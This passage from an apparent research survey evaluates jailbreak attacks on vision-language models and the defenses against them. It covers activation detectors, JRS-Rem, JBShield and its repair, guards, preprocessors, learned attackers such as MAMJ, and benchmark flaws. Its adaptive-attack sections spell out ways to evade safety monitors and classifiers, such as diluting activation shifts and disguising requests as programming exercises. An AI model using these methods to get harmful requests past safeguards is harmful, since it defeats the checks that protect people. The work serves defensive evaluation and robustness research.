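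2. At each layer $\ell$, take the activation at the last position of the input and convert it into scores $h_\ell$ for every token, as the model normally does only at its last layer.
3. Compute $F_\ell = \cos(h_\ell, v)$, which measures how strongly that layer leans toward refusal.
4. Add up $F_\ell$ over a range of layers chosen with six harmful and six harmless examples, and flag the input if the total exceeds a threshold. For LLaVA-1.6-7B, the range was layers 16 to 29.

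AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random harmful input above a random harmless one, and guessing gives 0.5. On LLaVA, HiddenDetect's reported AUROC was 0.997 on images from MM-SafetyBench and 0.846 on images from FigStep. On the same images, JailGuard got 0.859 and 0.715, and CIDER got 0.850 and 0.713.

Part of this result may come from the detector recognizing the prompt format. The harmless images came from MM-Vet, whose questions look nothing like the attack prompts, and three of the six harmful examples were worded like prompts in MM-SafetyBench and FigStep. In a text-only test, however, Jiang and colleagues included harmless questions in FigStep's style, and the detector still scored 0.976. The same control would be worth running with images.

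All of these attacks came from static sets. An attacker who knew about HiddenDetect could add a term to the attack's loss that penalizes exceeding the detector's threshold, as with CIDER, because every part of the detector's score has a usable gradient. Jiang and colleagues also found that jailbreaks produce weaker and later refusal signals than direct requests do, and that attacks succeed more often when the signal peaks late. So the changes that make a jailbreak work may also lower its detection score.

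Attacks of this kind have worked on text models. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) optimized inputs to cause harmful behavior while keeping the model's activations inconspicuous. These inputs got past trained classifiers, outlier detectors and monitors built on sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into more interpretable parts. Activations that evade a monitor seemed to be common, which makes it hard to fix a monitor by training it on more examples.

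### JRS-Rem

*Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (March 2026) presents JRS-Rem, which edits activations. Its developers noticed that jailbroken VLMs often add a safety warning to a harmful answer. They concluded that the model recognizes the harm, but the image pushes it out of the state in which it would refuse. JRS-Rem tries to undo that push:

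1. Average the activations of 50 harmful inputs that the model refused and 50 that it answered. At each layer, let $d$ be the direction from the refused average to the answered one, scaled to length 1.
2. Run each new input twice, with the image ($x$) and without it ($x'$), and compute the shift $\Delta = h(x) - h(x')$.
3. Measure how far the shift goes in the jailbreak direction, $s = \Delta \cdot d$, and what share of the whole shift that is, $\tilde{s} = s / \|\Delta\|$.
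4. If $\tilde{s}$ exceeds 0.2, replace $h(x)$ with $h(x) - s\,d$ before the model begins its answer.

Substituting the definition of $s$ gives $(h(x) - s\,d)\cdot d = h(x') \cdot d$, so the defense resets the activation's component along $d$ to the value it would have for the text alone. This should help only if the model would have refused the text alone, so the defense's developers don't claim that it stops text jailbreaks.

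HADES is a set of harmful requests with matching pictures and typed keywords. When the text was openly harmful, JRS-Rem cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's attack success rate (ASR) on HADES from 84.9% to 12.4%. When only the image showed the harm, ASR fell from 67.0% to 35.3%, as expected from the equation. But on two other VLMs, ASR fell below 10% in the image-only case as well, so the equation doesn't fully explain the results.

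The direction does seem to cause jailbreaks. Adding it to the activations for requests that LLaVA had refused turned 68% to 80% of them into jailbreaks, depending on the strength, while a random direction of the same size turned at most 1.6%. With the defense, LLaVA's score on MM-Vet fell only from 32.1 to 31.6, and its scores on two other benchmarks didn't change. Newer models have less to gain from the defense, at least against static attacks. Qwen3-VL-8B had an ASR of only 2.4% on HADES without it and 0.9% with it.

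### JRS-Rem's adaptive test

Unlike most developers of VLM defenses, the JRS-Rem team built an attack with full knowledge of the defense. The attacker knew LLaVA-1.5-7B's weights, the directions $d$ and the threshold, and minimized

$$L_{\text{jailbreak}}(x) + \frac{\lambda}{|I|}\sum_{\ell \in I}\max\big(0,\ \tilde{s}_\ell(x) - 0.18\big).$$

The first term makes ten agreeable openings more likely. The second, with weight $\lambda$, penalizes each monitored layer in $I$ where $\tilde{s}$ comes within 0.02 of the threshold. The attacker backpropagated through the defense, using a smooth approximation of its on-off switch. The attacker could replace the top quarter of each image (84 of 336 rows of pixels). One patch was optimized for 100 HADES examples over 3,000 steps of PGD. An "unaware" attacker optimized a patch on the model without the defense.

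| Patch | JRS-Rem | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware | Off | 79% |
| Unaware | On | 12% |
| Aware, λ = 0.1 | On | 14% |
| Aware, λ = 1 | On | 6% |
| Aware, λ = 10 | On | 12% |

Much of this evaluation follows the checklist for image defenses. The attacker knew the defense, the attack covered the whole system, and the developers tried several weights and measured any loss of performance in ordinary use. They also scored the patch on the same 100 examples they had optimized it for, which favors the attacker, as a worst-case test should.

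Nothing shows that the patch has any effect. The 100 examples came from the HADES images that combine pictures and typed keywords. On that set, with openly harmful text and no patch, LLaVA already had an ASR of 84.9% undefended and 12.4% with JRS-Rem. The unaware attacker's 79% and 12% are about what one would expect from unmodified images. The patch may even have covered a part of the image that helped the attack. An attack should first be shown to work against an undefended model, but this test left almost no room to show that, because the undefended model already answered most of the requests without the patch.

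The results for the aware attacker also look odd. Someone who knows the defense can always submit the unaware patch and get 12%, so the 6% at λ = 1 reflects a poor patch from this run, not the defense's robustness. The difference between 12% and 14% is two requests. The right figure is the best-of-suite ASR. For the four patches tested against JRS-Rem, it could be anywhere from 14%, if their successes overlapped completely, to 44%, if they didn't overlap at all.

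An aware attack that does no better than an unaware one has two possible explanations. Avoiding the threshold may really conflict with getting a harmful answer, in which case the defense is robust. Or the optimization may be poor. One reason to suspect the optimization is that Carlini, Nasr and colleagues made LLaVA produce chosen phrases every time when they could change the whole image, in at most 500 steps. Some further tests would help to tell the explanations apart:

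| Test | Result that suggests a weak attack | Result that suggests a robust defense |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the patch with random noise | ASR stays the same | ASR is clearly lower |
| Attack requests that undefended LLaVA refuses | The patch rarely works even without JRS-Rem | The patch works without JRS-Rem and fails with it |
| Plot both parts of the loss, then double the steps and restart | The loss is still falling, or restarts give very different results | Evasion succeeds, but the jailbreak loss stays high every time |
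| Optimize the whole image, separately for each request | ASR rises a lot | ASR stays near 12% |
| Optimize the image's vectors directly instead of its pixels | ASR rises a lot | ASR stays low |
| Score whole answers with a judge instead of agreeable openings | ASR rises a lot | ASR stays near 12% |

The developers should also try λ = 0 with the defense switched on. The penalty makes sense only if the attacker has to avoid triggering JRS-Rem, but an image that triggers it in some layers might still work.

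An attacker may be able to exploit the threshold, because it applies to the share $\tilde{s}$ rather than to $s$. Suppose an image shifts the activations by 10 units in total, 3 of them in the jailbreak direction. Then $\tilde{s}$ is 0.3 and JRS-Rem removes the 3 units. If the attacker adds enough unrelated change to bring the total to 20, $\tilde{s}$ drops to 0.15 and JRS-Rem leaves the 3 units in place. It is an open question whether an image can do this without ruining the model's answer, but a well-tuned attack on this loss should be able to test whether it can.

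### JBShield, a break and a repair on text

Outsiders have attacked JBShield, a defense for text models that reads activations. JBShield scores how closely a prompt's activations resemble those of harmful prompts (the toxic score) and those of known jailbreaks (the jailbreak score), and it flags the prompt only if both scores are high. Its developers reported an attack success rate of 0% on Llama 3 8B, even against versions of GCG adapted to the defense.

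In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) built an adaptive attack in stages and tested each stage on 100 harmful requests. Suppressing refusal alone got 6 harmful answers past the detector. Lowering only the toxic score got 47, and doing both also got 47. They report these last two results as 50.0% and 53.4%, which differ only because they exclude requests for which the search found no candidate, and the combined attack had more of those. Every candidate in the combined attack still had a high jailbreak score, but JBShield flags a request only when the toxic score is high too. Against the version of JBShield that also edits activations, the combined attack's success rate was 30.7%.

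Their proposed repair, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), measures how closely a prompt's activations match the model's refusal direction at three layers and five token positions. It flags a prompt if these 15 numbers are far from those of both ordinary harmless and ordinary harmful prompts. It lets through openly harmful prompts, which the model is supposed to refuse by itself. With the threshold set for about 5% false alarms, RTV caught all 164 of the prompts that Derya and Sunar made to beat JBShield.

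They then attacked RTV with full knowledge of it, and their best attack succeeded on 7% of requests while taking 13 times as many steps. Testing one's own repair this way is good practice, but the 7% is doubtful. The attack used an average of 515 of its 600 allowed steps, so more steps might have helped. And the part of its loss that was meant to evade RTV reads

$$\frac{\lambda}{D^2 + 10^{-6}},$$

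where $D$ is the prompt's distance from the harmless ones. The attack minimizes its loss and is supposed to bring $D$ down. But with λ = 0.1, this term is about 0.1 at a distance of 1 and 0.001 at a distance of 10, so minimizing it pushes the prompt away from the harmless ones and toward being flagged. This may be a misprint. If the code does the same, the attack was partly working against itself, which would also explain why the smallest of the five weights they tried worked best.

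A simpler attack, PAIR, gets past RTV more often. It uses a language model to keep rewriting a request in natural language, and it evaded RTV with 42% of 50 prompts, though some of those may not have led to harmful answers. A VLM with a detector like RTV would also face optimized images, but Derya and Sunar leave attacks on continuous inputs to future work.

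## Do safety prompts and safety classifiers hold up?

Safety prompts and safety classifiers (guards) make jailbreaks rarer, but they don't stop an attacker who can choose among several known attacks or learn from failed ones. In the most thorough test so far, an attacker who could choose among eleven fixed attacks succeeded on 66% of harmful requests against the best of five guards.

These defenses are popular partly because they don't require access to the model's weights. A company can use them with any VLM, including one it rents from another company.

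### Safety prompts and captions

AdaShield, which Yu Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds a safety instruction to the prompt. The fixed version, AdaShield-S, tells the VLM to examine the image for harmful text or objects before answering, and to refuse if it finds any. In the other version, AdaShield-A, a language model tries such instructions on example attacks and rewrites the ones that fail. The system saves the resulting instructions and picks one for each new input. The "Ada" is short for "adaptive", which refers to this rewriting, not to tests with adaptive attacks.

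A safety prompt helps when the VLM can already recognize the harm but would otherwise answer anyway. It doesn't give the model any new ability, which may be why the one-sentence prompt that Liu and colleagues tried worked well on LLaVA-1.5 and less well on other models.

ECSO (short for "Eyes Closed, Safety On"), from Yunhao Gou and colleagues (2024), relies on safety training being strongest for text:

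1. The VLM answers the request as usual.
2. The same VLM judges whether its answer is harmful.
3. If so, it describes the image in words and answers again from the description and the request, without the image.

The conversion to text therefore happens only if the VLM flags its first answer as harmful. If it fails to flag a harmful answer, the user gets that answer. Requests without an image skip the defense.

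### What a text-only guard can't see

Many guards read only text, but some also read images. Meta's Llama Guard 4 classifies text and images together. LlavaGuard judges whether an image is safe under a written policy. GuardReasoner-VL reads both text and images and writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

A text-only guard can't block a request that exists only in the image, however well its developers trained it. Write a request as a text $t$ and an image $v$. The guard computes its verdict $G$ from the text alone, so for any two images $v_1$ and $v_2$,

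$$G(t, v_1) = G(t, v_2) = G(t).$$

In a FigStep attack, $t$ is a harmless-sounding instruction to follow the text in the picture. That text might be a request for a poison recipe or a cake recipe, but the guard can't distinguish the two, however strict it is, so it has to block both or neither.

*Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang et al.) measured how often guards blocked six kinds of image attack. WildGuard, a text-only guard, blocked none of the attacks of five kinds. It blocked 52% of the sixth kind, which follows MM-SafetyBench, because the typed question beside the image still reveals part of the request. GuardReasoner-VL, which reads the images, blocked 69% to 77% of the image attacks, depending on the VLM behind it. But it also blocked about half of the harmless requests that were turned into images. These came from OR-Bench-Hard, a benchmark of harmless requests that sound harmful, so the rate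 would be lower on everyday traffic.

### Eleven attacks against five guards

For their main test, Zhang and colleagues put five guards in front of two small open VLMs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. They disguised each of 100 harmful requests in eleven ways. Five used text: set theory, formal logic, classical Chinese, Base64 and a programming exercise. Six used images: FigStep, a flowchart, faint text, partly covered text, MM-SafetyBench's typed phrase, and a grid that scatters parts of the request among harmless questions. Most of the eleven were published attacks or variants of them.

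With no guard, the share of requests broken by at least one attack (the best-of-suite ASR) was 89% on Qwen and 94% on InternVL3. With Llama Guard 3, the best single guard for both models, it was still 66% and 82%. The attacks' average ASR with that guard was only 17% and 20%, so reporting the average would make the attacker look about four times weaker.

The gap is this large because the attacks break different requests. On Qwen with Llama Guard 3, the strongest single attack had an ASR of 36%, while the best-of-suite ASR was 66%. That is roughly midway between the 36% it would have been if all the attacks had broken the same requests and the about 89% it would have been if their successes had been independent.

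GPT-5-mini judged the answers, and in a check against 100 hand-labeled ones it labeled about 5% of the harmless answers harmful. At that rate, eleven useless attacks with independent errors would together score 43%. The real inflation is probably much smaller, because Qwen can't decode Base64 and the Base64 attack never scored above 1% with any guard. The judge also missed 23% of the harmful answers, which lowers the score.

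ECSO did badly in the same test, with a best-of-suite ASR of 86% on Qwen and 95% on InternVL3. This is partly because five of the eleven attacks contain no image and so never trigger it. It is fair to include these attacks even though ECSO was designed for images, because an attacker can choose to send only text.

### Showing the guard more

The obvious fix is to put the image's content into words before the guard checks it. Zhang and colleagues built a preprocessor that does this, with an optional second check:

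1. The VLM transcribes all text in the image and describes the rest in one sentence.
2. The VLM restates the whole request in plain language, without answering it.
3. The guard checks the restated request. If it passes, the VLM answers the original input.
4. With the second check, the guard also reads the user's text together with the transcript, and the system blocks the request if either version looks harmful.

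Each cell below gives the best-of-suite ASR followed by the over-refusal rate on OR-Bench-Hard, both in percent. Over-refusal includes refusals by the VLM itself.

| VLM and guard | Guard alone | With preprocessor | With second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no guard | 89 / 26 | – | – |
| Qwen, WildGuard | 77 / 48 | 68 / 62 | 43 / 83 |
| Qwen, Qwen3Guard | 75 / 49 | 68 / 62 | 50 / 83 |
| Qwen, GuardReasoner-VL | 84 / 65 | 71 / 59 | 63 / 85 |
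| Qwen, Llama Guard 3 | 66 / 29 | 78 / 33 | 49 / 36 |
| Qwen, ThinkGuard | 79 / 44 | 81 / 47 | 58 / 62 |
| InternVL3, no guard | 94 / 60 | – | – |
| InternVL3, WildGuard | 86 / 75 | 70 / 82 | 49 / 89 |
| InternVL3, Qwen3Guard | 83 / 76 | 76 / 84 | 55 / 91 |
| InternVL3, GuardReasoner-VL | 88 / 82 | 76 / 84 | 69 / 91 |
| InternVL3, Llama Guard 3 | 82 / 59 | 81 / 63 | 61 / 64 |
| InternVL3, ThinkGuard | 83 / 72 | 81 / 73 | 62 / 82 |

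Repeat runs moved the ASRs by up to ten points, so small differences between guards mean little.

The preprocessor changed over-refusal by between −6 and +14 points. The second check lowered ASR for every guard on both VLMs but added 1 to 26 points of over-refusal. No combination got ASR down to 40% while keeping over-refusal below 70%. Llama Guard 3 on Qwen has the most attractive trade-off, with 36% over-refusal, but its 49% ASR means an attacker still gets a harmful answer to about half of the requests. The preprocessor also roughly doubled the running time compared with a guard alone.

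Transcription works well against image attacks. When WildGuard received the raw transcript, its block rate rose from 9% to 92% on the six image attacks, but also from 0% to 69% on harmless images. Llama Guard 3's block rate rose 70 points on attacks and only 9 points on harmless images. GuardReasoner-VL could already read the images, and its block rate on attacks rose 17 points. The best-of-suite ASR stays high because the attacker can switch to another disguise, usually the programming exercise.

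That exercise also explains why the preprocessor made Llama Guard 3 worse on Qwen. The guard blocked 94% of these attacks in their original form but only 21% of the restated versions, because the restatement often described only the programming task and left out the hidden request. The second check fixes this by giving the guard the original text as well.

Which defense looks better depends on whether the benchmark includes one attack, the programming exercise. With all eleven attacks, after correction for multiple tests, the preprocessor's improvement was statistically significant for none of the ten pairs of guard and VLM, while the second check's was significant for eight. Without the programming exercise, the preprocessor's improvement was significant for nine pairs and the second check's for two.

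Combining unrelated defenses seems more promising. SemanticSmooth paraphrases a request several times and returns an answer that agrees with the majority. On its own, it cut the programming exercise's ASR on Qwen from 59% to 2%, but the grid attack's ASR rose from 34% to 51%. When Zhang and colleagues added it behind WildGuard with the preprocessor and second check, the best-of-suite ASR fell to 30%. However, over-refusal stayed at 84%, and they tested this combination on only one guard and one VLM.

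### Attacking the preprocessor

None of the eleven attacks accounts for the preprocessor, so Zhang and colleagues also designed attacks that do and tested them on Qwen. In the most successful one, a language model is told how the defense works and rewrites a harmful request so that a short restatement sounds harmless but a full answer would still contain the harmful details. With a single rewrite and no feedback, this attack had an ASR of 65% on the undefended VLM and 7% against WildGuard with the preprocessor.

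When the attacker could see whether the system had blocked or refused the request, and could rewrite it up to eight times, the attack success rate rose from 7% to 38%, or to 31% in a second run. Against the second check, the rate was 25%.

The system answered 94% of the requests in the 38% run, but most of those answers were harmless. A request for propaganda about the Korean War, for example, had become a request for a balanced article on the war's origins. Zhang and colleagues conclude that to get past the guard, the attacker has to remove what made the request harmful.

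This may be partly true, but the attack's design suggests another explanation. The attacker rewrote a request only after a block or refusal, so the search ended at any answer, even though the test counted only harmful ones. The same mismatch between loss and goal weakened many tests of image defenses. An attacker who compared each answer with the original request and kept rewriting after harmless ones might well exceed 38%.

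Two other attacks did worse. The first split the request between the text and the image. Its ASR was 34% on the undefended VLM and 28% behind WildGuard alone, but only 5% with the preprocessor, which joins the two parts before the guard reads them. The second let the rewriting attacker choose between text and four kinds of image, and its ASR was 34%, no better than text alone. The VLM couldn't follow images that were too unclear for the preprocessor to transcribe. This protection depends on using the same VLM for both jobs. If a company used a cheaper model for transcription, an attacker could look for images that only the main model can read.

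### Attackers that learn from feedback

All five guards in that study check only the request. A guard can also check the answer, which avoids the problem of disguised requests as long as the answer is in plain language. Tests with automated attackers also cover guards that check the answer.

*IDEATOR* (2024) introduced an attack that uses one VLM against another. The attacking VLM writes a text prompt and an image description, which an image generator turns into an image. After the target answers, the attacking VLM analyzes what went wrong and revises the prompt and the description. It makes seven separate attempts of three rounds each, so it can try up to 21 image-text pairs per request.

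In *IDEATOR*, an attacking VLM made image-text pairs that succeeded against an undefended MiniGPT-4 on 94% of 100 harmful requests, after an average of 5.34 queries. The plain requests succeeded 35% of the time, images in the style of MM-SafetyBench 66%, and a single image optimized with Qi and colleagues' white-box method 68%. The comparison with the optimized image favors the attacking VLM, which tailored its images to each request, while the optimized image had to work for all of them. The same image-text pairs also succeeded on 75% to 88% of the requests against three other VLMs.

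That attacker starts from scratch with every request. Cui, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker*, trained one that carries lessons over from one request to the next. They call the method MAMJ, for Meta-Adaptive Multimodal Jailbreaking. It adjusts a written attack strategy $s$ and the attacking model's weights $w$ to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\frac{J(q, y) - 1}{4}\right],$$

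where $q$ is a harmful request, $y$ is the target's answer to the resulting attack, and $J$ is a judge's score from 1 to 5. The judge compares the answer with the original request, so a harmless answer to a watered-down version earns little. Training has two stages:

1. A language model diagnoses each failed attack, and another revises the strategy to address the failures. The method keeps a revision only if it raises the average score.
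2. With the best strategy fixed, reinforcement learning changes the attacking model's weights to raise the score further.

On GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the attacker's success rate was 35% before training, 69% with the improved strategy alone, and 82% after both stages. Without further training, it reached 79% on Gemini 3 Pro Preview and 83% on Seed 2.0, a newer model from ByteDance.

Cui and colleagues then tested MAMJ and two earlier feedback attacks, IDEATOR and VisCo, on GPT-4o with four defenses. Two of the defenses, AdaShield and VLMGuard-R1, change the prompt. VLMGuard-R1 does this by having another model reason about the input and rewrite the user's prompt. The other two are guards, and against these an attack counted as successful only if the harmful answer also got past the guard. The table gives attack success rates on the 1,680 questions of MM-SafetyBench.

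| Defense | VisCo | IDEATOR | MAMJ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2% | 61.9% | 82.0% |
| AdaShield | 39.4% | 48.0% | 52.7% |
| VLMGuard-R1 | 34.7% | 42.7% | 49.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 39.6% | 41.1% | 54.2% |
| LlavaGuard | 44.2% | 49.6% | 64.2% |

Each defense cut MAMJ's attack success rate, by 18 to 33 percentage points. LlavaGuard helped least against each of the three attacks, perhaps because it is meant for judging images and this test used it to filter answers.

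MAMJ's figures are lower bounds on what an attacker could achieve against these defenses, assuming the judge is right. Cui and colleagues trained the attacker once, on GPT-4o with no defense in place, and reused it unchanged. They could have adapted it to AdaShield, for example, by running the same training on GPT-4o with AdaShield switched on. They also gave it only two rounds per request. And an attacker could combine methods. On the hate speech questions, IDEATOR had an ASR of 59% against AdaShield, compared with 43% for MAMJ, even though MAMJ did better overall.

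The judge's score was also MAMJ's training objective, so MAMJ might have overfit to that judge. To check, Cui and colleagues had a different model rescore the answers from undefended GPT-4o, and the ASRs hardly changed.

### The same false confidence without hidden gradients

These failures don't involve gradient masking, because the attacks on guards and safety prompts above don't use the defended model's gradients. But testing against a narrow set of attacks gives the same false confidence as gradient masking. It misses jailbreaks that use another disguise, including some that other researchers have already published. The ASR is then low because the test is narrow, not because of the defense.

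WildGuard with the preprocessor had a best-of-suite ASR of 68% on Qwen, but it would have seemed to work if a developer had tested it only on FigStep, where ASR fell from 16% without a defense to 3%. Testing more FigStep images, or spending more effort on each, wouldn't have closed the gap between 3% and 68%, whereas better optimization often does expose gradient masking.

Tests on static images can also understate how vulnerable a model is. On undefended GPT-4o, MM-SafetyBench's original images had an ASR of only 10%, compared with MAMJ's 82% on the same questions. A defense tested on the original images could have lowered ASR by at most ten points, and even an ASR of zero would have revealed little about its effect against MAMJ.

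A guard that blocks exactly 0% of several kinds of attack probably isn't receiving the harmful part of the request. Looking at the results for each attack separately is more useful for finding this problem than the five warning signs of gradient masking, which don't detect it.

Average ASR over the attacks can't replace best-of-suite ASR, because the average can fall while the best-of-suite figure rises. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the number of paraphrases in SemanticSmooth from five to ten, eight of the eleven attacks became less successful and the average ASR fell from 23.5% to 22.0%. The best-of-suite ASR went from 81% to 83%, a change well within the noise. A developer who looked only at the average would conclude that doubling the defense's computation had improved it.

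## Do multimodal jailbreak benchmarks measure robustness?

Multimodal jailbreak benchmarks measure how often particular attacks work, which is useful for comparing models but mostly isn't a measure of robustness. None of the six examined here reports an attack optimized through a defense, so a good score can't show that a defense would withstand an attacker who knows about it. Some also have more basic problems, such as unreliable judges, images that contribute nothing to the attack, and a lack of harmless requests.

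### How simple defenses reach zero

By 2024, published results looked contradictory because simple attacks broke most VLMs, yet simple defenses stopped the same attacks almost completely. Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2024) set out to explain this in *The VLLM Safety Paradox*.

One of the defenses was fine-tuning on VLGuard, a small dataset of safe and unsafe images with instructions. This fine-tuning had cut FigStep's attack success rate from over 90% to zero on three VLMs. AdaShield-A's safety prompts had cut it to zero on two VLMs and from 70.5% to 10.5% on a third.

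Guo and colleagues found that the defended models also refused many harmless requests. In one test, they showed the models safe images and asked for a description. In another, they used MM-SafetyBench questions that had been reworded to remove the harm, with a blank image or none. Refusals rose sharply in both tests, for VLGuard and for AdaShield's fixed prompt. The second test is less clear-cut because some of the questions made no sense without their original image, so Guo and colleagues looked only at the change in refusals from the undefended model.

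They then built a fake defense, an instruction to add "I'm sorry" after answering. A common kind of judge searches each answer for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and counts it as a refusal if it finds one. By that rule, the fake defense worked about as well as the real ones:

| Test | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| FigStep, ASR | 46–66% | Near 0% on all three VLMs |
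| MM-Vet (harmless questions), refusals | 0% | Nearly 100% |
| MM-Vet, accuracy | – | Slightly lower on InternVL2, modestly lower on two LLaVA models |

The accuracy scores show that the models still answered the harmless questions. A benchmark with only this judge and only harmful requests would have ranked the instruction among the best defenses available.

VLGuard does more than add an apology. *MMJ-Bench* (Weng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested it with a trained classifier as the judge, and ASR was still zero on LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6 for all eight attack variants. But on Qwen-VL, FigStep's ASR fell only from 42% to 33%. VLGuard's images include typed text, so the LLaVA models may have learned to refuse pictures that look like FigStep's.

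VLGuard also left MM-Vet scores about the same or slightly higher on three of four VLMs. This is consistent with the refusals that Guo and colleagues found, because MM-Vet consists of ordinary questions about ordinary pictures, and a model can answer those well yet still refuse harmless requests that resemble its safety training. Weng and colleagues also trained their own versions with 5,000 added ordinary examples, so the two studies' models weren't identical.

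### Judges that disagree

Cohen's kappa measures how far two judges agree beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers on which the two judges agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected if their verdicts were unrelated. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, but two judges who each call a random 10% of answers harmful will agree on 82% of all answers and have a kappa of 0. When Guo and colleagues compared the keyword rule with Llama Guard, most of the kappas were close to 0 or negative.

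We can't tell from this which judge was wrong. The keyword rule checks for refusals, while Llama Guard checks for harmful content, and an answer can contain neither. Some of MM-SafetyBench's topics also fall outside Llama Guard's definition of harm.

In other cases, the keyword rule fails in the opposite direction from the "I'm sorry" test, by counting refusals as successful attacks. Qwen2.5-14B, a text-only language model, had an ASR of 11.1% on one part of VLGuard when given only the instructions. Adding captions of the images raised its ASR to 79.9%, but the model was often declining to answer in words that weren't on the keyword list.

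More capable judges disagree too. *MMJ-Bench* ran its attacks on six VLMs from 2023 and 2024, using 200 requests from HarmBench, a text benchmark that comes with its own trained classifier. These are the average ASRs according to GPT-4 and to that classifier:

| Input | GPT-4 | HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 29.2% | 22.6% |
| Blank image | 44.5% | 39.9% |
| FigStep | 51.7% | 25.1% |
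| MM-SafetyBench | 39.1% | 22.2% |
| HADES | 54.1% | 26.4% |
| Qi and colleagues' method, ε = 16/255 | 41.5% | 36.5% |
| Qi and colleagues' method, ε = 64/255 | 39.5% | 36.6% |
| Qi and colleagues' method, no limit | 44.1% | 39.8% |
| ImgJP (optimized on several models) | 46.1% | 42.1% |
| AttackVLM (optimized through queries) | 42.3% | 38.1% |

HADES is the strongest of the eight attacks when GPT-4 judges the answers and the sixth strongest when the classifier does. Weng and colleagues suspect that the VLMs often describe the harmful content of a picture without carrying out the request. GPT-4 counts such a description as harmful, but the classifier may not. The GPT-4 judge's prompt probably contributes to the disagreement, because it includes the answer but not the request.

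*MMJ-Bench* doesn't report comparing either judge with human judgments, so it's hard to say whether readable images or optimized ones are the bigger threat to these models.

Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *OmniSafeBench-MM*, tried to fix this by splitting the verdict into three scores. $H$, from 1 to 10, is how much harm the answer could do. $A$, from 1 to 5, is how well it fulfills the request, and $D$, also from 1 to 5, is how detailed it is. An attack succeeds only if

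$$H \ge 3, \quad A \ge 3 \quad \text{and} \quad D \ge 3.$$

A vague description of a picture rightly fails this test. But the paper doesn't name the model that assigns the scores or report how well those scores match human ones, so we can't tell how accurate this stricter rule is.

Differences of this kind make ASRs from separate papers nearly impossible to compare. For FigStep on undefended LLaVA-1.5, published figures include 15% in *OmniSafeBench-MM*, 36% in Lu and colleagues' tests, 51% and 84% from the two judges in *MMJ-Bench*, and 66% and 90% in *The VLLM Safety Paradox*, which took the 90% figure from the VLGuard paper. Both the judges and the requests vary across these results.

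### When the image contributes nothing

A multimodal benchmark can also fail to test how a model handles images. If the text alone reveals the harm, which researchers call leakage, a model can refuse without using the image, and a defense that processes only text will appear to be multimodal.

The VLSafe benchmark pairs harmful instructions with ordinary photographs. Guo and colleagues gave only the instructions to Llama 3.1 8B, a language model without image input, and the attack success rate was 0.7%, compared with 58.3% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which also received the photographs. VLSafe may therefore show that adding a picture makes a model less likely to refuse, but it can't show whether a defense can interpret pictures.

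MM-SafetyBench's text prompts reveal less of the harmful content in its images. On the typed-phrase images, the same language model had an attack success rate of 77.7% when given only the text and 38.3% when also given a caption of the image, so some of the harmful content was only in the image.

VLSBench, by Xuhao Hu and colleagues, tries to prevent leakage by pairing unsafe images with harmless text. *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for guards, used VLSBench to test 15 guards and general models acting as guards. They flagged an average of 63% of the inputs, with individual results from 21% to 100%. GuardReasoner-Omni-7B flagged all of them, but it also flagged many harmless images in another test.

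JailBreakV-28K, a collection of about 28,000 attacks, has another form of the same problem. Many of its entries pair jailbreaks written for text models with unrelated images. A VLM should resist these attacks, but a lower ASR on them is mostly evidence about defenses against text attacks.

A bigger problem is that optimizing the image seems to have added little or nothing on most models other than InstructBLIP. In the *MMJ-Bench* table, a blank image raised average ASR from 22.6% to 39.9% by the HarmBench classifier, and only one of the eight attacks did better. Even on the two MiniGPT-4 models, which ImgJP had used to make its images, blank images had ASRs of 60.5% and 73.5%, compared with 51% and 60% for ImgJP. On InstructBLIP, optimized images had ASRs of 27% to 47.5%, compared with 10.5% for a blank one.

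On LLaVA-1.5, CIDER cut the attack success rate (ASR) of Qi and colleagues' 16/255 adversarial images from 58.5% to zero. Without CIDER, a blank image had an ASR of 59% on the same model. CIDER checks whether denoising changes an image's similarity to the request. A blank image has no noise to remove, so it would probably pass, but *MMJ-Bench* doesn't report that test. If it does pass, an attacker could get past CIDER by sending a blank image instead of an optimized one.

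An attack can also be too hard for the model under test to understand. In *OmniSafeBench-MM*, undefended LLaVA-1.5 had an ASR of 0% on CS-DJ, which surrounds the harmful part with distracting pictures, and 0.67% on MML, which scrambles the request and explains how to decode it. These rates leave a defense almost no room to improve. Jia and colleagues nevertheless interpret a rise in MML's ASR after VLGuard training as a possible new weakness. The rise is from 0.67% to 1.13% in their table, but from 0.93% to 1.73% in their text.

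### Harmless requests that look harmful

A detector can catch every attack in a benchmark by recognizing the benchmark's wording. FigStep and MM-SafetyBench reuse a handful of text prompts, such as a request to explain the activity named at the bottom of the image. *Omni-UBench* tests for this by attaching prompts of this kind to harmless images from a general benchmark. The table compares how often six systems flagged the real attacks and the harmless imitations:

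| System used as a guard | MM-SafetyBench flagged | FigStep flagged | Harmless imitations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiGuard | 100% | 100% | 84% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal, fine-tuned as a guard | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 93% | 93% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 99% | 37% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 70% | 90% | 25% |
| OmniGuard-3B | 38% | 74% | 2% |

MultiGuard flags every attack in MM-SafetyBench, but it also flags 84% of harmless inputs that imitate the attacks' format, so it barely separates the two. The gap between its flag rates on attacks and imitations is 16 percentage points, compared with 36 for OmniGuard-3B, which looks poor on the attacks alone, and 48 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Across all 15 systems, the average false alarm rate on the imitations was 46%. The imitations aren't a perfect match for the attacks, since their images don't contain the typed phrase that the prompt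 mentions.

Wang and colleagues also replaced inputs with blanks of the same size. MultiGuard flagged 79% of the blanked image inputs and Qwen2.5-Omni-3B flagged 99%, although nothing harmful was left in them.

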